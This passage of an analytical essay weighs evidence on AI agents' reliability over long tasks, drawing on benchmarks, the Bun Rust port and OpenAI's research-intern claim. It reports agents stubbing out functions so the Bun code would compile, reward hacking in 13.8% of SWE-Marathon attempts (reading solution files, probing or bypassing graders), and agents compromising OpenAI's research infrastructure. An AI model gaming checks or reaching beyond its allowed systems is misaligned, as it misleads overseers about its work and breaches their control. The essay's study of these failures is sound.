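These numbers are invented, but Peng and colleagues also collect measured results that point to a positive residual in software work. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software issues arranged in 100 chains, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures later in the chains, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code. Inherited mistakes probably caused somewhat fewer than 318 failures, because an agent that fixes a bug once may fail on a second try under the same conditions.

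In another benchmark, SWE-Milestone, agents scored about 80% or higher when they attempted each stage of a project from a clean copy, but the best score was 38% when they worked through the stages continuously. Peng and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't give a residual yet, because a tester would first have to multiply the stage scores along each project's path.

The harm could come from the mistakes themselves or from the growing record of past work that the model has to read. Peng and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sinha and colleagues varied only the number of errors in the earlier outputs, keeping the position in the task and the format of the record fixed. Models were more accurate when the record contained fewer errors, so past errors reduce accuracy beyond any effect of length.

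Tests of unassisted success leave out a manager's corrections, which matter when comparing agents with junior staff. If a manager reviews the valuation on Monday evening and corrects the debt figure, the agent starts Tuesday with something close to ChainSWE's correct starting point.

### What goes wrong along the way

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for the kinds of error that become more common as tasks get longer. They built series of tasks on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and increased the minimum number of actions within each series by inserting necessary steps or joining separate tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude models, and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's classifications agreed well with those of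 human experts (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), although the experts agreed less with each other (0.61).

As tasks got longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate the failures. In one planning error, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it finished transferring the data. In a typical memory error, the agent loses track of a restriction the user stated at the start. The shift suggests that length brings problems of its own, because the mix of errors would stay roughly constant if longer tasks only gave agents more chances to make the same mistakes. However, some of the shift may come from how the tests are built, since joining several tasks together gives agents more to plan and remember.

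Better memory would not be enough for agents to complete whole projects. In *Take It From Here*, Chen (2026) gave six agents existing software projects, the full record of earlier conversations, and a new request. On average, they delivered everything the client wanted in 4.95% of cases. None of the six produced a fully correct set of updated requirements, but when Chen supplied the correct requirements, complete deliveries rose only to 8.11%. The software still built 96% of the time and its existing features passed their tests 91% of the time, but the tests for the requested change passed only 9% of the time.

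*OSWorld 2.0* provides some evidence on another possible cause of failure, changes that occur while the agent is working. Ten of its workflows include such changes, for example the email about the expense claim. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 earned 45% and 46% of the partial credit on these workflows, compared with about 49% on the whole set. Agents do miss such changes, but the difference in scores is small and comes from only ten workflows, and most agents also failed most of the workflows in which nothing changed.

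Stopping too early seems to matter more for some models than for others. GPT-5.5 scored about 14% whether it could take 150, 300 or 500 steps. A higher limit would hardly have helped, because the model used only 95 steps on average when allowed 500. The older o1 had a similar weakness on METR's tasks.

Agents also do little to find or fix their own mistakes. *OSWorld 2.0* divides their activity into five-step segments and classifies each one. Verification made up 9.8% of the segments, and error recovery and repair made up less than 7% for every model. Even the best agent left four out of five workflows incomplete, so the repair share wasn't low because there was little to repair.

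### Three attempts at the same task

If agents failed through random slips, a manager could just ask for another attempt. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested how far that works on 100 everyday tasks, such as checking a bill or planning a trip, derived from more than 10 million real requests to AI assistants. Agents work in folders with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated. The tasks are small, typically taking an agent a few minutes, but the study repeated them unusually many times. Twelve models made three attempts at each task at each of three levels of reasoning effort, in up to five scaffolds, for 53,100 runs in total.

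GPT-6 Astra did best, passing 62.5% of single attempts, averaged over scaffolds and effort levels. The table compares its results over three attempts with what we would expect if each attempt were independent and passed at that rate.

| Result of three attempts | Independent attempts | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| At least one passes | 94.7% | 75.1% |
| All three pass | 24.4% | 48.8% |
| All three fail | 5.3% | 24.9% |
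| Some pass and some fail | 70.3% | 26.3% |

Astra's failures cluster on particular tasks. It passed about half of the tasks every time, failed a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the rest. Koc (2026) notes in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that a language model judged each run only once, which may account for some of the variation. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail. Random grading errors make attempts look less consistent than they are, so the failures may be more clustered than these results suggest. But a judge that misreads the same criterion every time would have the opposite effect.

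One task shows how a single requirement can cause repeated failure. The agent has to choose a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at, and name the files that support the choice. Of 531 attempts by all the agents, 522 picked the right restaurant, but only 152 passed, and 331 failed solely because they didn't name the required files. Nearly all the attempts would have satisfied a user who only wanted somewhere to eat. Under the all-criteria rule, trying again helps little if the agent regularly leaves out the same thing.

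Similar clustering appears in a test that doesn't use an AI judge. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, a set of 676 tasks on Apple computers in which a script checks the final state of the machine. The best setup, Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold, solved 73.7% of tasks on the first try, 85.2% at least once in four tries, and 58.6% in all four. If the tries were independent, the last two figures would be 99.5% and 29.5%. OpenClaw's ready-made instructions for common chores probably contribute to the clustering. The agent solved 89.4% of tasks that matched one of these instructions, but on tasks that matched none, the scaffold lost its advantage over a plain agent that works from screenshots.

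Retries help a project less when an agent's failures cluster on the same tasks. Suppose a project has eight parts like *ShellBench*'s tasks, and a manager lets Astra try each part up to three times and always recognises a sound result. If every attempt were independent, all eight parts would succeed about 65% of the time. At the measured success rate of 75.1% per part within three tries, all eight would succeed only about 10% of the time, assuming that success on one part doesn't affect the others.

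Repeated attempts can also test Ord's original idea. If each task has its own constant failure rate and the mix of difficulty is the same at both lengths, an agent should succeed twice in a row on eight-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on 16-hour tasks, because either way it has to get through 16 hours of work without a fatal error. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that in METR's original data, the five leading models succeeded twice in a row more often than they succeeded once on tasks twice as long.

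One explanation is that agents become more likely to fail as a task goes on, though Ord now believes the opposite. Another is that the time people need for a task is only a loose guide to how hard it is for an agent. On METR's enlarged suite, the result depends on how METR obtained the task lengths, and the analysis rests on assumptions that the data can't confirm. To settle the question, researchers would have to give agents the same task at several lengths.

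### New facts overnight, and experience from earlier work

In a project of several days, unlike a long afternoon's work, circumstances change between sessions. In *ClawMark*, most agents did worse on the second day of three-day tasks than on the first. They may have missed the changes, carried over mistakes from the first day or faced harder work on the second. Peng and colleagues' method could help distinguish these explanations if testers also started some agents on the second day from a correct version of the first day's work.

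Several days on the same project should also help a worker, who gets to know the files and learns what the client wants. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents benefit in the same way. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks for roles in fields such as finance, law and health care. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and an agent must pass each one to unlock the next. The models don't change, but agents can keep notes and reusable procedures from earlier assignments.

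In one version of the exam, an agent that fails an assignment receives feedback and may revise its work once. This resembles ordinary supervision more than most agent tests do. Across 17 combinations of model and scaffold, the median gain over a single submission without feedback was only 5.3 percentage points. With feedback, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed all five assignments in 23.3% of the series.

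Simple compounding nearly reproduces those two figures. An agent with a 76% chance of passing each assignment it reaches would pass about 47% of all assignments and complete about 25% of the series. So the results don't clearly show that Opus 5 got better or worse as a series went on. Experience may still have helped if the later assignments were harder, because the two effects would partly cancel out. Testers can start an agent at any assignment with the files it needs, so they could check this directly by comparing agents that begin at the fourth assignment with agents that have worked through the first three.

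## Software projects that run for days

In May 2026, AI agents supervised by one engineer translated more than half a million lines of code from one programming language into another in 11 days. The code was that of Bun, a toolkit for running, testing and packaging JavaScript programs. Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5.

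No agent finished any of the everyday projects in *HandsOffBench*. Agents could finish this project in large part because software could easily check their work.

### The old program as specification

Sumner had written Bun in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it. Mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run.

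Sumner wanted Rust code that looked like a mechanical translation of the Zig, with the same structure and behavior. The 535,496 lines of Zig therefore specified what each part of the new program had to do, and very few assignments come with such a complete description.

The test suite provided a second check. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they work no matter what language Bun itself is written in. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

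Agents first wrote Rust versions of all 1,448 Zig files without trying to compile any of them. Compiling then produced about 16,000 errors, which up to 64 agents worked through in parallel. The agents turned to the tests next, and the number of failing test files in Bun's automated build system fell from 972 to 23 in two days. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* puts the writing at about two days, the compiler errors at 12 hours and the tests at about five days, so getting the code to work took more than twice as long as writing it.

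### What the engineer did

Sumner ran about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand out work to agents. In a typical loop, one agent wrote or repaired code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, without the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One reviewer found code that the compiler had accepted but that would release memory while another component was still using it.

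Before any of this, Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and he tried the resulting guide on three files. After that he mostly read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Two minutes into the first full run, agents sharing a folder began to undo each other's work, so he banned the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to explain it, and the problem stopped within hours.

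The empty stand-ins show how an automatic check can mislead, because the code compiled but no longer did anything. Tests would probably have exposed many of these functions later, but Sumner found them sooner by reading the code. Before merging it, he also confirmed that the tests were running.

The port therefore doesn't count as unassisted success, and Sumner gave far more expert direction than a manager normally gives a junior. But agents did work alone for long stretches. According to Gergely, they fixed compiler errors from midnight until 11:30 in the morning while the team slept. The workflows also determined when the work was finished, so if an agent stopped early or wrongly declared success, the loop assigned the remaining failures to another agent.

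### Six thousand hours, mostly in small pieces

METR counts a working month as 167 hours, so three engineer-years come to about 6,000 hours. That is far beyond any horizon on METR's chart, but METR wouldn't count the translation as a single task because most of it was easy to divide among engineers. The work averages about four hours for each of the 1,448 files, which is well within the range of METR's tasks.

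Some of the work did depend on the whole program. Agents had to untangle circular dependencies between components before the code could compile, and many tests involve several components. Still, the port is better evidence that agents can finish a very large project made of separable, checkable pieces than that they have a time horizon of thousands of hours. The 6,000-hour figure is also one person's estimate of how long the work would have taken by hand.

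At Anthropic's public prices, the port cost around $165,000, or about $27 per estimated hour of human work, not counting Sumner's own time. METR pays its contractors $50 to $100 an hour. If Sumner overestimated the human effort threefold, the agents' work cost about $82 an hour. At that price the agents would no longer be a bargain, but they would still be much faster.

### What the tests missed

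By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but broke in the new one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a Zig check contained a step that the development server needed. Rust leaves this kind of check out of released versions, along with anything inside it, so the step was missing for users but still ran in debugging builds. In another case, an agent had left a temporary number in the code with a note that a later phase would replace it. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects hit the limit.

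In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, asks why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million lines of new code that nobody had reviewed, when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. The objection is partly right, as the 19 regressions show. But the port only had to behave like the old version, which is a lower standard than having no bugs, and tests are good at detecting differences. The Rust compiler also catches memory errors that tests miss, except in the roughly 4% of the code marked "unsafe", which bypasses some of its protections. Sumner did read a lot of the new code alongside the original, though nobody could read a million lines closely in 11 days.

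Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported in May that critics accused the developers of changing some tests so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says the team skipped or deleted no tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them.

Outside users have confirmed some of the benefits. The database company Prisma ran the same script on both versions. The old one passed 900 MiB of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. In July the software developer Willison (2026) found the Rust version inside his copy of Claude Code. But Kelley points out that the smaller program size Sumner advertises came partly from engineering that the team could have done in Zig.

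*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announced the first stable release on 20 August, 14 weeks after Sumner merged the port. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen, a long-time user, lists a series of missed release dates from 7 July onwards and counts more than 5,000 open proposed code changes. The release also contained many new features, so the port can't account for the whole delay. But the 11 days cover only the time it took to pass the tests, and getting to a version for general use took about nine times as long.

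The number of later bug fixes is a poor measure of translation errors because Bun keeps adding features. A September update repaired a fault that version 1.4.1 had introduced, and Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, reports 166 fixed issues in October.

Gergely concludes that others could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, a very robust test suite and a large budget. The bank in the earlier example has no equivalent of the test suite, because nobody has a correct valuation of the packaging manufacturer to compare with the agent's. The bank could check the agent's work more easily if the task were to move an old spreadsheet model into new software, because every figure in the new version should match the old one. Some office work can be checked this way, but it is a small part of what a first-year analyst does.

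### Twenty projects without a supervisor

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 large technical projects, mostly software, with no engineer to correct them. Experts estimate that each project would take a person 40 to 400 hours. Agents get two to ten hours, depending on the project. Several projects resemble the Bun port, such as translating a 70,000-line Java program into Rust. In others, agents must build a working copy of Slack or Excel, or train a small language model to a set standard.

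Thirteen combinations of model and scaffold made five attempts at each project, or 1,300 attempts in total. No combination succeeded on more than 30% of its attempts. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 but not Fable 5, so the best agents of late 2026 probably do better.

The scores are also less certain than they look, because they come from only 20 projects. Desai and colleagues calculate their error bars as if all attempts were independent, which gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points for a score of 30% over 100 attempts. But *ShellBench* showed that repeated attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. If all five attempts at each project had the same outcome, the standard error would be about 10 points.

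Even the translation projects differed from Bun's in ways that made them harder. Attempts used 27.2 million tokens on average (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while the Bun port used about 79 billion, some 2,900 times as many. Both figures include text that the model read repeatedly from a cache. Bun's agents could also run every test they had to pass. In *SWE-Marathon*, most projects come with some visible tests, but stricter hidden ones decide the result. Bun had no hidden tests before the merge, and users later found the limit on file names.

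Failures in *SWE-Marathon* often came from agents that checked their own work badly, declared the project impossible or stopped too soon. Sumner's workflows were built to deal with these weaknesses by having other agents review each change and continuing the loop as long as any test failed. Running *SWE-Marathon* with workflows like his, first on the original budget and then on a larger one, would show how much of the difference comes from the loop and how much from spending more.

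### When agents look for a way around the check

Desai and colleagues found reward hacking in 13.8% of attempts, or about 180 of the 1,300. They used a language model to help read the record of each attempt and rate how suspicious it was. Milder cases include reading a solution file or probing the scoring software. In the most serious cases, the agent hands in work that deliberately bypasses the check. The 13.8% measures how often agents tried to cheat, so it doesn't show how much of their score came from cheating.

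These attempts happened even though Desai and colleagues had tried to close the loopholes. Before accepting a project, they had an agent look for ways to pass without doing the work, and they revised any project where it succeeded. Most projects also combine several kinds of check. For the copy of Slack, ordinary tests check the messaging system while an agent clicks through the interface, and the final score is the lower of the two. The software therefore fails if it is unpleasant to use, or if it has an attractive interface but doesn't work.

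Automatic checks let an agent work for days without a person reading everything, but in that time the agent may find weaknesses in the checks. Employers therefore have to spend some of the time they save on supervision writing checks and testing whether an agent can get around them.

### What twelve more hours of work add

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measures how agents' results improve during a long run. Human experts would need an estimated 57.2 hours on average for each of its 134 tasks, and agents can work on each for at least 12 hours. The tasks include work on software, scientific data, games and mathematical proofs, and 19 are professional assignments in fields such as finance and law.

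Agents get feedback by running their own tests or simulations as often as they like and by submitting work to a separate judge, which scores it on hidden cases or criteria and returns a result. On many of the professional tasks, the judge's comments imitate several rounds of review by a client. *EdgeBench* lets agents revise many times, whereas the *Continual Learning Exam* allowed only one revision. Agents that continued with the same work did better than agents that started over, so feedback on earlier attempts seems to be more useful than extra independent tries.

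Five models each made three 12-hour attempts at every task. Averaged over all tasks, their scores closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β).

S(t) is the average of the best scores reached by time t, S_max is the curve's ceiling, t_mid is the time at which the curve reaches half that ceiling, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S_max is 60 points, t_mid is two hours and β is 1. The average score would be 30 after two hours, 51 after twelve and 55 after twenty-four, so the second twelve hours would add only about four points.

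The fit is close for each model (R² of at least 0.997, where 1 is perfect). A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12-hour run to within a point. A company could use such a curve to decide how long to let agents run on a large set of similar tasks. However, an average of many scores that can only go up is bound to be fairly smooth. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39, so the data are only weak evidence for this particular formula.

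A manager also can't use the curve to predict when one assignment will be ready. On single tasks, scores often stayed flat for hours and then jumped, and sometimes the work got worse. Declines don't appear in the curve because it records the best score so far, but in an office somebody would have to notice that the version from hour eight was better than the one from hour twelve. The score also doesn't show how many assignments an agent finished to a client's standard, since a rise from 40 to 50 points could come from partial progress on all of them.

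*EdgeBench* reports that agents' learning speed doubled about every three months among models released since September 2025. Learning speed here means how quickly scores improve within a run, so this result doesn't confirm METR's doubling time. The tasks were also chosen because they reward continued effort and give informative feedback, which much office work doesn't do.

### Twice as many code changes

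Companies care less about benchmark scores than about whether they get more finished software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues usually review before merging) per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

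The table shows how work at the company changed. Spending on Claude Code is measured from July 2025, when the records begin.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Claude Code spending per developer per month | $42 | $856 |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
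| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level, but AI may not have caused all of the increase. Developers started using AI tools in different months, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by only about 12% at first, and most of the gain built up as developers used the tools more.

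Two stricter methods give average gains after adoption of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He et al. think these methods underestimate a gain that grows over time, because they attribute the rapid rise in early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI adoption. Developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

Developers could also have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, but this is less likely because pull requests grew larger and new features and bug fixes increased. Still, pull requests only measure activity, and the study didn't measure what the added code was worth to customers. The company was also a favorable case because it had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects. When developers adopted AI, output rose by 44% in repositories created since 2022. It rose by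 12% in older ones, which could be due to chance.

Review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded mostly by letting AI tools do the reviewing, as Sumner did. The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise, which is mildly reassuring, but that figure wouldn't reflect security holes or code that is hard to maintain.

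### Fewer releases than the code would suggest

Users benefit only when a company releases the software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, according to an MIT Sloan article from September 2026. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap is smaller. Release counts are also imprecise, because one release can contain a single correction or, like Bun 1.4, fixes for more than 2,900 issues.

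Even so, one would expect such a gap, given the review queue in He and colleagues' company and Bun's 14 weeks between merge and release. Writing code is one step among several, and the people who review, test and approve the code haven't sped up as much as the writing has. A company that gives its juniors' programming to agents would save the juniors' time, but it would probably need either more time from its senior engineers or enough trust in automatic checks to let those engineers read less code.

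## OpenAI's automated research intern

He and his colleagues counted pull requests, which measure how much code a company produces but not how often an agent finishes its assigned tasks. OpenAI has measured how often agents finish tasks in its own research organisation. It cites the results as evidence that AI could do junior-level work by the date forecast.

### "Plausible" by September

On a livestream in October 2025, Altman said OpenAI thought it "plausible" that it would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including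 some that would take an experienced person a few days.

Altman's sentence gives a date, which *Three Observations* did not, and the word "intern" identifies a comparison group. But the sentence doesn't specify a task length, a success rate or a limit on how much help the assistant may get. The word "plausible" makes the forecast hard to disprove, much as "may" did in *Reflections*, because a company that missed the date could still say that success had been plausible.

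In March 2026, before the September deadline, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) in MIT Technology Review described the goal as an "autonomous AI research intern" for tasks that would take a person a few days. So OpenAI didn't choose that task length in September to suit its results, although by March it had had five months since the livestream to see how its models were developing.

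The September definition is also somewhat looser than Heaven's description. It covers only well-defined tasks, and the system works under human direction, whereas Heaven described it as "autonomous". These can mean the same thing if direction only means that a person chooses and explains the task, but if it includes corrections along the way, the September definition is much easier to meet.

Neither Altman's sentence nor the September definition includes a required success rate. Under a literal reading of "can", a system that can carry out tasks of a few days has met the definition once it has finished one or two of them. A bank hiring someone to value companies would want to know how many of her past valuations had been right.

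The definition also leaves out conduct. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. These may not have been the agents its researchers use as assistants, but an employer would expect any intern to stay out of systems unrelated to the assignment.

### How OpenAI decides that a task succeeded

OpenAI looks at what its researchers asked coding agents to do as part of their work, rather than at tasks written or collected for a benchmark. It counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its usage figures cover most but not all agent use.

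An AI agent, called an "agentic classifier", judges whether each task succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by the estimated time a human would need. It leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and its September chart of success over time omits any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 different users.

This approach avoids several weaknesses of benchmarks. The person who set the task wanted the result, and nobody selected the task because current models fail at it or tidied it up so that software could score it. The agent also works with the same files and tools as the researchers.

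Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers delegate 100 tasks, of which 30 clearly succeed, 30 clearly fail and 40 are uncertain. The success rate among the clear cases is 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. It is easy to tell from the records whether a script ran or crashed, but much harder to tell whether an analysis reached the right conclusion, and results on METR's open-ended tasks suggest that agents are weaker at such work. The exclusions therefore probably make agents look somewhat better than they are.

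The human times are also uncertain, probably more so than METR's estimates, because a researcher's request is often less precise than a test task and may change during the work.

The records also cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate. A researcher who expects an agent to fail will usually do the task herself, so agents' success rate on delegated tasks is likely to be higher than on all research tasks of the same length. Managers choose interns' assignments in the same way, so the delegated tasks are a reasonable basis for judging an assistant, but they are a poor one for estimating the share of AI research that agents could take over.

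### From 13% to 35% in seven months

In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen between January and July across several ranges of task length. It also said that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention, so an agent could count as successful in these figures even if a researcher had helped.

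OpenAI's 18 November update uses a stricter measure. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, it gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention. From March to October, that share rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

Agents did far better at some kinds of research work than others. The table combines figures from TechRadar, Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), and the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The categories vary in breadth, so they may overlap.

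| Kind of work | Estimated success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems, which run finished models | 25% |

Programming's place at the bottom is surprising, because agents do best on coding benchmarks and translated Bun in 11 days. But the Bun translation had a complete specification and 60,000 tests. Code that serves a new model to millions of users probably has neither, and it also has to be fast and economical. Task length may explain part of the difference, if a typical monitoring task is short and a typical piece of inference code takes days to write.

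OpenAI cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Based on the success rates in the table, if researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%. If researchers learned from experience and made 80% of the tasks monitoring, the rate would rise to 68% with no change in the agents.

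The figures could also understate how much the agents improved. In September, OpenAI wrote that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work, and the tasks within each range of length may have become harder too. OpenAI could distinguish improvements in the agents from improvements in delegation by giving each new model the same set of old assignments.

### No figure beyond eight hours

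The definition of the research intern mentions tasks of a few days, but neither the main text of the September post nor the coverage of the November update in TechRadar, Infobae and iXBT gives a success rate for tasks longer than eight hours. OpenAI may have too few examples, because the September chart excluded any task-length range in which fewer than 50 people delegated work.

The closest evidence on multi-day work comes from people and agents working together. TechRadar reports that researchers using coding agents could test experimental tools in one day, which had previously taken several. Agents therefore contribute to projects of that size, but the time saved doesn't show that an agent could complete one on its own after a researcher explained it.

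Drawing METR's curve through OpenAI's two ranges gives a rough estimate of the missing figure. The table gives separate estimates for March and October, with the ranges treated as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the geometric means of their endpoints.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks (reported) | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks (reported) | 13% | 35% |
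| Success on 24-hour tasks, three working days (calculated) | 3% | 17% |
| 50% time horizon (calculated) | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% time horizon (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

A curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two points, so the fit of this one is untested. It is also being extrapolated to three working days, more than four times the length of the tasks in the upper range. The true figure could easily be 10% or 25% rather than 17%. Still, the pattern would have to break sharply for agents to finish most three-day tasks unassisted, since they finish only 35% of tasks that take up to a day.

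The calculated rate also rose about fivefold in seven months. If OpenAI's agents keep improving at roughly that pace, the September announcement may have been about a year early rather than fundamentally wrong.

### Agents or a human engineer

In an internal OpenAI survey, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, Infobae reports. This seems to go well beyond the original forecast, since a mid-career engineer is more capable than an intern.

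The sample is only 28 people, but if it were random, the true share would still almost certainly be above 80%. The main difficulty is that choosing the engineer means giving up every model released since 2024, including for small jobs such as looking up an error message or plotting a result. Models are also available at midnight and can work on several things at once. By mid-October more than two thirds of the researchers had run at least four agents simultaneously, according to iXBT. A researcher could sensibly prefer the model even if the engineer would do any single three-day assignment better.

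In a separate survey, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their access to frontier coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. These are large sacrifices, but the choice was hypothetical.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic relied on a similar survey of how its staff used its models, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. It also said its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

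Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, seems to be the only person who has compared a model with an actual intern. He told The Information in July that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. Brown knows the work well, but he was speaking for himself, at a conference where OpenAI was recruiting. "Most tasks" could also mean the many small tasks a researcher needs done in a week.

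The researchers also said that agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop", which somebody has to review before running an idea at larger scale. TechRadar adds that finished-looking work, like the memos in *DAYJOB*, can contain mistakes that take a person considerable effort to correct.

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with every idea they named for both models.

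Few people expect an intern to supply the central idea for a major project, so none of this counts against the intern claim. The need for close review matters more, because a supervisor who has to redo much of an assignment gains little from delegating it, even if the draft arrives quickly.

Agents are also expensive. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day in October, up from $1,500 in September and a little over $600 in mid-August. The 90th percentile in October was $23,000 a day. Over 21 working days, the median comes to about $50,000 a month, more than most employers would pay a junior employee, though OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices.

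### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google

Estimates based on benchmarks would make the intern claim look easy to meet. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR has tested, the 80% time horizon roughly doubled with every five extra points on this index, so people use it to estimate horizons for models METR hasn't measured. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's own version of the index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours on their own. That is a full working week, which is longer than the few days in OpenAI's definition.

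The technology writer Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that company records contradict such estimates. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Argon, it published a chart of success by task length similar to OpenAI's, but covering only one period. Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates from the Epoch index put these lengths at roughly six hours for Google's model and nine hours for OpenAI's, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

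Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for delegated tasks that fail because the request was ambiguous or impossible, or because a tool broke. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, an agent reaches 80% overall only on tasks short enough that it would otherwise complete 94% of them. Naam found that the uncertainty in this correction didn't change the overall conclusions much.

Naam also claims that the horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's records grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict, so the gap between the records and the extrapolations is widening. If that continues, agents won't do reliable multi-day work by the dates the extrapolations give, even if benchmark results keep improving at the same pace.

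### How much of the gap is real

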